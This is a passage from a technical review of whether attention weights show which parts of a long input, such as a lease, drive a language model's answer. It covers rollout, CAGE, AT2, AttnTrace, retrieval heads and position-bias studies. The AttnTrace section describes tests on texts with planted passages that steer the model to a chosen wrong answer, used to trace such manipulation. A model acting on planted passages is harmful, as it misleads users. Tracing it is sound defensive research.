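The weights were a good guide to importance only in the first layer, before any mixing. Rollout did far better from layer 3 on. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and reached a correlation of 0.70 in the last layer, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, which rules it out for a 53,000-token lease. On the pretrained model DistilBERT, rollout's advantage almost disappeared. In a sentiment task, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the weights.

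Attention rollout treats attention weights as proportions of information, so it ignores the value vectors and counts the attention on a sink in full. It also averages over heads and leaves out the feedforward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to a regression model, cautions that terms like "influence" describe what rollout encodes, not exactly what happens to the model's vectors.

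The fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is another strong assumption. Without the residual connection, "ninety" would get 0.72 in the example instead of 0.18. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated a separate proportion for each layer. Using these proportions instead of one half brought rollout about 85% closer to the measured influence of each position, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. But they use rollout to model the effect of position and average over many texts, so their result doesn't show that the corrected version would find the right clause in a particular lease.

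Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour early tokens in models that write from left to right, because the causal mask lets more positions attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model by appending the answer to the prompt and adding up only the attention from the answer's tokens. On questions about short passages, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention and observes the effect on the output. The adaptation may not have been the best possible one, but it kept a basic limitation of rollout, which ignores the output probabilities. Rollout can trace attention from the tokens of "2 October" back to earlier text, but it cannot show whether that text made the answer more or less likely.

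### Reasoning through the model's own notes

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reuse facts it has already restated. If its reply has restated the ninety days from page 40, it can take the number from the reply when it works out the date. Page 40 may then get very little attention when the model gives its answer, although the answer depends on that page.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method named CAGE that follows influence through the generated text. It starts from any method that can score how much each earlier sentence, in the prompt or the reply, affected each new sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. With these scores in a matrix *A*, the total influence is

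$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

$A$ contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. Suppose the note about ninety days gets 0.9 of its score from the clause and 0.1 from the user's question, while the date gets 0.80 from the note, 0.05 from the clause and 0.15 from the question. Methods that discard the scores of generated sentences would score the question three times as high as the clause. CAGE gives the clause 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.77 and the question 0.23.

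Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with such methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset and models. The gain also depended on the underlying scores. For Qwen 3 8B on multi-step questions, CAGE reduced the area under the probability curve (lower is better) from 0.305 to 0.230 when the scores came from removing sentences, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 when they came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

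The 40% average gain reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which uses maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. The test measures how many of the needed sentences get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. But an accurate method would score lower on this test if one sentence mattered much more than the others.

Like rollout, CAGE adds up paths linearly and makes every row sum to 1. Even if a note hardly depends on any earlier sentence, raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001 still become 0.67 and 0.33. The experiments are good evidence that the prompt affects answers through intermediate sentences, but Walker and Ewetz did not measure how much attention the models gave to their notes.

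### Averages over heads

Averaging attention across heads can hide a passage that only a few heads attend to. Suppose 4 of a model's 1,280 heads each give the notice clause a weight of 0.8, and the rest give it 0.0001. The clause's average weight is 0.0026. A section heading that gets 0.01 from every head has an average nearly four times as large, even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

Kobayashi and colleagues found large differences even between layers in a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word with the German word that received the most attention when the model read the English word. The error rate was 29.8% in the best layer and averaged 68.5% across layers. When they used the lengths of the weighted vectors instead of the attention weights, the figures were 25.0% and 60.4%. Some researchers therefore learn a separate weight for each head, or look for retrieval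 heads, which attend to the needed text and help copy it into the output. Choosing heads doesn't remove the other problems, because later layers may not use what a head passes on.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions predates most of this work on transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned text classifiers built on a BiLSTM. This older type of network reads text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and the classifier predicts from the average.

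Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. Attention's correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out for IMDb film reviews, and 0.20 and 0.16 for questions about CNN news articles. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM, which mixes information across words before the attention layer, with a network that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews.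 This suggests that the mixing is a major cause of the disagreement. In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the evidence convincing.

They did contest Jain and Wallace's argument that very different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction. For each text, Jain and Wallace had kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", with practically the same prediction. The search often found very different weights, but not for the records of patients with diabetes, which contain a few telltale words.

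Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that these weights had not come from a trained model, whose attention parameters are fitted together with the rest of the network. They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. The models succeeded, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had set separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist. The classifier reduces an average review of 179 tokens to a single number, so many sets of weights can produce the same result.

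Another objection was that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When all words had equal weight, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, to see which weights helped it most.

| Weights given to the simple model | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia | F1, IMDb |
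|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights contained useful information about which words matter for the task, and the alternative weights were much worse except on anaemia. This shows that the weights pick out words that are informative in general, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words in a given prediction, which is what causal importance measures.

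Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test closer to ablation. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They removed the vectors entering the attention layer rather than the words themselves, so earlier mixing couldn't explain a mismatch between a vector's weight and its effect. In models that attend to whole sentences, the top-weighted sentence usually had a larger effect than a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing either sentence left the decision unchanged. Redundancy explains some of this, as with the two copies of the notice clause. Several sentences can each reveal that a question is about sports.

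Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and repeated the test with an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

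### What carries over to large transformers

None of these three papers tested a transformer with many layers, and Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention among the cases that might behave differently. Mixing should be a bigger problem in large transformers, because a 40-layer transformer mixes words again in every layer, while a BiLSTM classifier mixes them before a single attention layer. Abnar and Zuidema's results show the same problem in a small transformer, where the correlation fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

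The argument from alternative weights is harder to apply to transformer language models. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing any of the vectors, but in a transformer, new weights in one layer change the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Most of their classifiers also had only two possible outputs, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so fewer sets of weights are likely to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted in 2019 that shuffling the weights disrupted predictions much more on the CNN questions than on the two-way tasks. Claim 1 doesn't need this argument, because the correlation and removal tests directly address whether the weights a model actually produced predict the effects of ablation.

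Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about tasks that don't need attention mostly doesn't apply to transformers, which, unlike BiLSTMs, can't move information between words without attention. They also distinguished explanations that are merely plausible from those that are faithful to the model's computation. A heat map that is only plausible is little help to someone who wants to know whether page 40 of a document affected the date in the model's answer.

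Their objection to weights set by hand still applies, and it affects tests of claim 3. Forcing the heads to attend to the notice clause may put the model into a state that never occurred in training. If the answer stays wrong, the intervention itself could be the cause, so the result wouldn't prove that attention was irrelevant to the original error.

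## What comparisons of attention with ablation found

Several research groups have compared attention weights directly with ablation, and the results depend heavily on which attention heads they count. The simplest score averages each token's weight across all heads and layers, then adds up the averages within each sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this score as a baseline for ContextCite, on Wikipedia questions and news summaries.

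In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this average of attention weights did better in that comparison than the other attention-based scores they tried. It came close to ContextCite for some models but was very inaccurate for others. The weights alone don't show whether the average is accurate for a given model, so you would still need to run ablations to check.

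Adding up attention weights across tokens also favours long sentences. A sentence of sixty tokens with an average weight of 0.001 scores 0.06, while a notice clause of ten tokens with a weight of 0.005 each scores 0.05.

### AT2: one coefficient per head

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, gives each head its own coefficient. The score of a passage *s* is

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

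where $a_h(s)$ is the total weight that head *h* gives to the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients $\theta_h$ from ablations, once for each model:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a context, a question and the model's answer.
2. Hide each token of the context with probability ½, using an attention mask, and compute the probability of the original answer. Do this 32 times per example.
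3. Start with equal coefficients, which give the plain average. Adjust them until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but after that, attributing a new answer requires no ablations. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model, even when it had to recompute attention weights that the software hadn't stored.

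Suppose a model's three attention heads give the notice clause weights of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.01, and a section heading weights of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.40. The heading has the higher plain average, 0.31 against 0.21. If ablations show that only the first head's weights predict much, AT2 might learn coefficients of 2, 0.1 and 0 for the three heads. The clause then scores 1.20 and the heading 0.09.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It correctly answered 21 yards and added that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. When the model wrote this second sentence, one attention head in layer 19 put large weights on those three numbers in the report. A head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 gave more weight to words that seem unrelated. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly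 arbitrary token. AT2 gave high scores to the tokens about the field goals, much like a linear model fitted to 256 ablations of the report.

The full evaluation used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on one summarisation and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients, and ContextCite's linear model fitted to 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations of each text. They measured how much the log-probability dropped when they removed the five top-scoring pieces. They also measured the LDS, which tests how well a method's scores predict the effects of random ablations. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as the linear models fitted to a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly.

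Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. But the coefficients followed no common pattern across models. The large ones were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would not apply from one model to another.

These results show that attention weights contain a lot of information about causal importance, but taking their plain average loses much of it. The LDS somewhat favours AT2, as it does ContextCite, because both methods learn from random ablations. The log-probability drop has less of this bias.

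Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits of their method. A weighted sum ignores interactions between passages, such as two facts that matter only together. A model also attends to text that is relevant to any likely next token, not just the one it writes. If "cat" has probability 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both.

### Few tokens per passage, and attention divided among passages

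*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested attention scores on texts with planted passages that lead the model to a chosen wrong answer. Each method had to pick the five passages most responsible for the answer. Each HotpotQA question came with 50 retrieved passages, and the MuSiQue documents were the long ones from the TracLLM tests. The table gives precision, which was the same as recall on HotpotQA.

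| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Averaged attention | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 0.99 |

AT2 did better than averaged attention on the long documents and worse on the retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may differ from task to task. Coefficients learned on ordinary questions may therefore be less reliable on unusual texts than the AT2 experiments indicate.

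AttnTrace uses the plain average over heads, with two changes. The first is to score a passage by its five highest-weighted tokens instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues noticed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and that the weights on the rest are noisy. They suspect that the model uses the few high-weight tokens to collect information from the surrounding sentence. If so, these are relay tokens, and the weight on a token such as a full stop is informative about its sentence even though the token has almost no content.

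The second change deals with attention that several passages share. If *m* tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/*m*. Wang and colleagues proved a more general limit for keys that are merely similar. In an experiment, as they replaced more ordinary passages with planted ones and kept the total length fixed, the highest weight on any important token kept falling. If the lease states a notice period ten times, each copy could therefore get little attention, and each would also score near 0 under leave-one-out.

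AttnTrace therefore runs the model on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. With five planted passages, a subset contains two of them on average, so attention is divided among fewer of them. The repeated runs make AttnTrace about ten times slower than averaged attention. It takes 8 seconds per HotpotQA answer, compared with 135 seconds for TracLLM.

Precision here measures whether a method finds planted text, which is not quite the same as causal importance. In a separate test that came closer to ablation, Wang and colleagues took MuSiQue documents with three planted passages each and removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer 77% of the time before the removal and 1% of the time afterward.

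### Attention on outdated facts

A model can also attend to text and then correctly disregard it. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) gave models lists of 16 one-sentence records, such as "The code for NARO is 4821." Two records gave older values for the item in the question, and a third, the current record, gave the correct one. The current record was clearly causally important, because hiding it with an attention mask changed the answer every time the model had been right. Hiding a random record changed the answer at most 5% of the time in the four models below.

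| Model | Correct answers | Outdated record got more attention than the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% |

The attention sink on the first token explains part of this, because an outdated record sometimes comes first. Controlling for the sink gave shares of 48%, 29% and 65% for the first three models.

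In the last two rows, Yi attended more to an outdated record in most cases and still answered every question correctly, while Gemma did so less often but got 44% of the answers wrong. Outdated records caused Gemma's errors, since its accuracy rose to at least 98% when Allchin hid all records except two chosen by a small network trained to find the current one. So these attention averages were a poor guide to which record determined the answer and to which model the outdated records would mislead. Similarly, if a lease came with a superseded draft of its notice clause, a large attention weight on the draft would not show that the model had relied on it.

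Attention was a much more accurate guide to the right text when only one record matched the question. In that setting, the part of the text with the most attention was the right one in 99% of the cases that Allchin's small transformers, trained from scratch, answered correctly.

Attention pooled over heads was worse at identifying the needed records when a question required two, the first of which pointed to the second. Qwen2.5 and Yi models answered 81% to 95% of these questions correctly, but when Allchin ranked the records by pooled attention, the two needed records ranked highest in at most a tenth of the correctly answered cases. Attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, did no better. A single head, chosen on separate examples, ranked both records highest in 39% to 71% of cases, so pooling hid some information that was present in individual heads.

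### Retrieval heads

Researchers can also look for useful attention heads by their behavior, without ablating text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used needle tests, in which a model is asked for one fact (the needle) hidden in long, unrelated text. One needle was that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the ideal way to enjoy sunny weather in San Francisco.

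A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token in its answer, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They classed heads with an average above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything.

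Wu and colleagues then disabled heads and ran new needle tests. With the top 50 retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With the retrieval heads disabled, the models still wrote fluently, but one recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. If only some of the retrieval heads were disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park.

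The effect was smaller on more realistic questions about recent news articles. Disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in two tests. Disabling them also made answers worse when the model reasoned in writing first, but hardly affected answers it gave directly from what it had learned in training.

Even with all heads intact, models sometimes failed to find the needle. When they made something up, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, and when they extracted the wrong text, the heads attended to the wrong place. This fits the claim that misplaced attention causes errors, but Wu and colleagues didn't redirect the heads to see whether the answers improved.

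Disabling a head is also a different experiment from removing text. It shows that the model depends on the head's output, but not that a clause with an attention weight of 0.6 mattered twice as much as one with a weight of 0.3. AT2 and Allchin's experiments test that interpretation more directly, because they compare the weights on particular pieces of text with the effect of hiding that text.

### Query-focused retrieval heads

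Copying is a narrow test, since a model that paraphrases a clause or calculates a date from it may never repeat the clause's words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention each head gives to the relevant passages while the model reads the question. They needed only 70 questions about long chat histories, with the relevant messages labeled, and did not need the answers.

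In Llama-3.1-8B, this method and the copying test agreed on only 8 of their top 32 heads. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less harm. That is surprising, because only the copying heads had been selected on needle tests.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to find relevant messages in chat histories. To remove attention that doesn't depend on the question, they subtracted the score each message got when the question was "N/A". The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant messages that were ranked among the highest. Each group of heads, whether selected or random, contained 16.

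| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Using selected heads instead of all of them made a difference of 12 to 16 points. Heads that Zhang and colleagues selected on inputs of 32,000 tokens worked almost as well on 128,000 tokens as heads selected at the longer length. For Llama, recall was 85.2 with the first set and 85.6 with the second. The recall of a similar method that uses all heads fell from 85.2 at 32,000 tokens to 78.2 at 128,000.

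Giving Llama-3.1-8B only the top-ranked passages improved its accuracy by more than 10% over the full input, both on the chat histories and on claims about books. This is a kind of ablation, because it removes everything the heads rank low. It shows that the remaining passages are often enough for a correct answer, but the model may not have been using them when given the full input.

### RoPE and the overlap between heads

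Retrieval heads have to match a question with text thousands of tokens away, so they depend on how the model encodes distance. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied this in models that use RoPE, which rotates pairs of query and key entries at different speeds. In the original version of RoPE, the fastest pair makes about 650 turns over 4,096 tokens, while the slowest turns by less than half a radian. The slow pairs can therefore help a query match a distant key without depending much on the exact distance.

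Bayram first repeated the test of disabling whole heads, on inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Disabling 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced needle accuracy from 100% to 0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 heads reduced needle accuracy to 58%. Disabling the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

Next, Bayram set some of the 128 entries to zero in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads. Removing the 32 slowest-rotating entries cut accuracy to 17.5%, while removing 32 random ones left it at 98%. Removing only the 16 slowest reduced accuracy to 88.5%, but removing them from other heads in the same layers had no effect. The slow entries also mattered in the four other models Bayram tested this way, though the size of the effect varied.

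Retrieval heads can substitute for one another, as repeated passages can. Bayram removed 16 entries from each of 30 heads in OLMo-2, one head at a time, and accuracy never fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the slowest entries from 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and removing them from all the retrieval heads lowered it by about 98 points. Someone who disabled heads one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

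Different detection methods also find different retrieval heads. Bayram compared two methods, one based on where a head attends just before the answer and the other on where it attends while the model generates the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads found by either method were found by both. A chart of "the retrieval heads" therefore depends on the detection method, as the small overlap between copying heads and query-focused heads also shows. Such a chart is still much better evidence than an average over all heads, provided its author has checked that the selected heads predict the effect of removing text.

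### Relevant text and influential text

Even well-chosen heads may be better at finding text that is relevant to a question than text that influenced the answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that work as classifiers, choosing from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Like AT2, its method learns one set of coefficients for the heads from ablations, here leave-one-out. It also counts attention from the positions just before the last one, which accounted for the largest part of its improvement over AT2.

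The attention method was tested on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the supporting evidence. On 20 of 24 models, its top-ranked passage was supporting evidence more often than leave-one-out's, although it had learned only from leave-one-out scores. The two methods were roughly tied when removing a single passage could change the answer. Attention did better when the evidence appeared more than once or the model could answer without the context, because leave-one-out then gives every passage a low score.

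The attention scores also tended to identify the evidence for the correct answer when the model had answered incorrectly. This helps a tenant checking what her lease requires, but not an engineer looking for the sentence that misled the model. Attention can therefore score better against human-marked evidence by selecting text that was not causally important to the model's answer.

### How long the tested inputs were

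Most of the direct comparisons used texts far shorter than the 53,000-token lease.

| Research | Attention compared with | Length of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Effects of hiding text | Wikipedia articles of at most 20,000 characters, about 5,000 tokens |
| Outdated records | Effects of hiding text | 16 sentences |
| Jevidence | Evidence marked by people | About 37 sentences, table rows or similar units |
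| AttnTrace | Planted passages | Up to 18,409 words on average, about 25,000 tokens |
| Retrieval heads | Effects of disabling heads | 1,000 to 50,000 tokens in the search for heads |
| Query-focused heads | Labelled passages and disabled heads | 90,000 to 120,000 tokens for the labelled passages |
| RoPE study | Effects of disabling heads | 1,024 to 4,096 tokens |

The research with the longest inputs in the table compared attention with labels, not with the effect of removing each passage. Allchin also tested inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but software had to discard most of the text before the question arrived. In one test with 16,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7% of answers were correct when the software kept the tenth of the text with the most accumulated attention, compared with 98% when a selector trained on where the evidence was chose the text to keep. That attention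 accumulated before the model had seen the question, so the result is only weak evidence about the weights the model uses when it answers.

No published study seems to have moved the same passage to different depths in inputs of more than 32,000 tokens and measured both the attention it receives and the effect of removing it. Wu and colleagues varied the depth of the needle but averaged over depths when selecting attention heads. It is therefore unknown whether the weights of well-chosen heads predict importance as well on page 40 of the lease as on page 1 or page 80.

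Compute can't be the main obstacle, because this experiment doesn't require attributing every sentence. Testing 100 documents at ten depths, once with the passage and once without it at each depth, would take 2,000 runs. At 53,000 tokens per run, that is about 106 million tokens, the same as one leave-one-out attribution of the lease.

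## The lost-in-the-middle effect, from its discovery to current models

To measure a position effect, researchers ask a model the same question about the same documents several times and change only the order. Let $a_p$ be the share of questions the model gets right when the answer passage is in position *p*. The usual summary is the gap between the best and the worst position:

$$\Delta = \max_p a_p - \min_p a_p.$$

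If a model is right 76% of the time when the answer passage comes first out of 20, 54% when it comes tenth, and 63% when it comes last, the gap between its best and worst positions is 22 points. The model has all the text it needs in every case, so the gap would be near 0 if it used all parts of its input equally well.

The gap doesn't show the shape of the curve, because a steady decline in accuracy from the first position to the last can produce the same 22 points. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, use a stricter measure. They add the first position's advantage over the middle to the last position's advantage over the middle, and set the result to 0 unless both are positive. The example above scores 22 + 9 = 31 points, while a steady decline scores 0.

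### The 2023 experiments

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. The study used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer paragraph that annotators had marked in Wikipedia. Each model read 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question. An output counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

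The table shows the models' percentage of correct answers with 20 documents (about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo), with no documents, and with the answer passage alone.

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
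| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

Given 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points of accuracy when that document moved from first place to tenth. With the document in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did slightly worse than with no documents at all.

People usually cite this result, which was the most extreme of the four. The gap was 4.2 points for Claude-1.3 and 4.5 for MPT-30B-Instruct. LongChat-13B had a large gap of 16.1 points, but it did no better with the passage in last place than in tenth, so its curve is not really a U. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better only with the passage at the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better with it at either end. GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues tested on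 500 questions because of the cost, was more accurate than the others but still had a U-shaped curve.

Adding documents lowered accuracy mainly when the answer was in the middle of the context. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of documents from 10 to 30, the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 76.9% to 73.4% with the answer in the first document, and from 61.0% to 50.5% with the answer at the worst position they measured.

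They also tested some simpler explanations. Search results are normally sorted by relevance, so a model might have learned to rely on the top ones. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, the U-shaped accuracy curve remained, with slightly lower accuracy at the very start. The curve also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although this made the task easier at every position.

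### Random keys, and asking the question twice

A second task used almost no natural language. Each model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and had to return the value for one key. The longest lists were about 15,000 tokens. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position, although the task only required finding an exact match and copying the value next to it.

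Liu and colleagues then put the question before the data as well as after it. When the question comes only at the end, the causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the documents. With the key stated in advance, GPT-3.5-Turbo retrieved the correct value from every 300-pair list, and the other models were nearly perfect.

However, asking the question twice hardly helped with the 20 documents. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer passage came first and fell slightly when it came elsewhere. Reading without knowing the question seems to explain most of the failure on random keys, but it can't be the main problem with the documents, where the model also has to choose between passages on the same subject.

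### Accuracy is not attention

These experiments are evidence for claim 2 only. Liu and colleagues changed the order of the documents and counted correct answers, but did not measure attention weights. Later papers sometimes describe the result as a finding about attention. For example, *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites their work as showing that models "often pay less attention to information placed in the middle".

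That may well be true, and other researchers have measured attention by position directly, but a U-shaped accuracy curve doesn't establish it. A model could give the tenth passage as much attention as the first and still take its answer from a distractor, or combine the right facts wrongly, as in the version of the lease where the model miscounted the ninety days.

### The gap in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the 20-document design with eight models in four languages, using 500 questions per language. The models ranged from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, and included GPT-5.2, since succeeded by GPT-6. All eight answered without reasoning first. The table shows the gap between the best and worst of five positions, in percentage points.

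| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

No model has a gap close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. Li and colleagues still find a U shape in most of the curves, but it is shallow. They conclude that larger models have less position bias. In English, this trend is clear only up to about 30 billion parameters, and above that size the gap stays between 2.1 and 2.8 points. In Arabic, the trend among the open models is closer to the reverse. Qwen3-8B has a gap of 2.3 points, and DeepSeek-V4, with 200 times as many parameters, has a gap of 6.2 points.

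The new test is also easier than the old one, because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents from the same question set instead of the similar-looking ones that a search system returns. They report no run without documents, so some of the flatness in accuracy across positions could come from what the models already know. If a model answered 80% of the questions from memory, a 22-point gap on the remaining questions would appear as 4.4 points overall.

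Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, kept the retrieved distractors of the 2023 design and found larger gaps. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy before the additional training their paper studies.

| Documents | Answer passage first | Worst position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.9% | 61.5% | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 67.0% | 58.8% | 8.2 points |
| 30 | 67.3% | 53.8% | 13.5 points |

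As with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the added documents lowered scores at positions away from the start. The 8.2 points for 20 documents are more than twice the 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B in English. The two tests also differ in model generation, questions and scoring, so the difference can't be attributed to the distractors alone, but there is other evidence that distractors matter. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested four models with three types of distractor and found that the position effect varied with both the type and the number of distractors.

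### Models that reason before answering

Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with the models writing out their reasoning before answering. The accuracy curves became flatter, and the paper describes such models as nearly immune to position bias. In English, though, the gaps without reasoning were only 2.1 and 2.7 points, so there was little position bias to remove.

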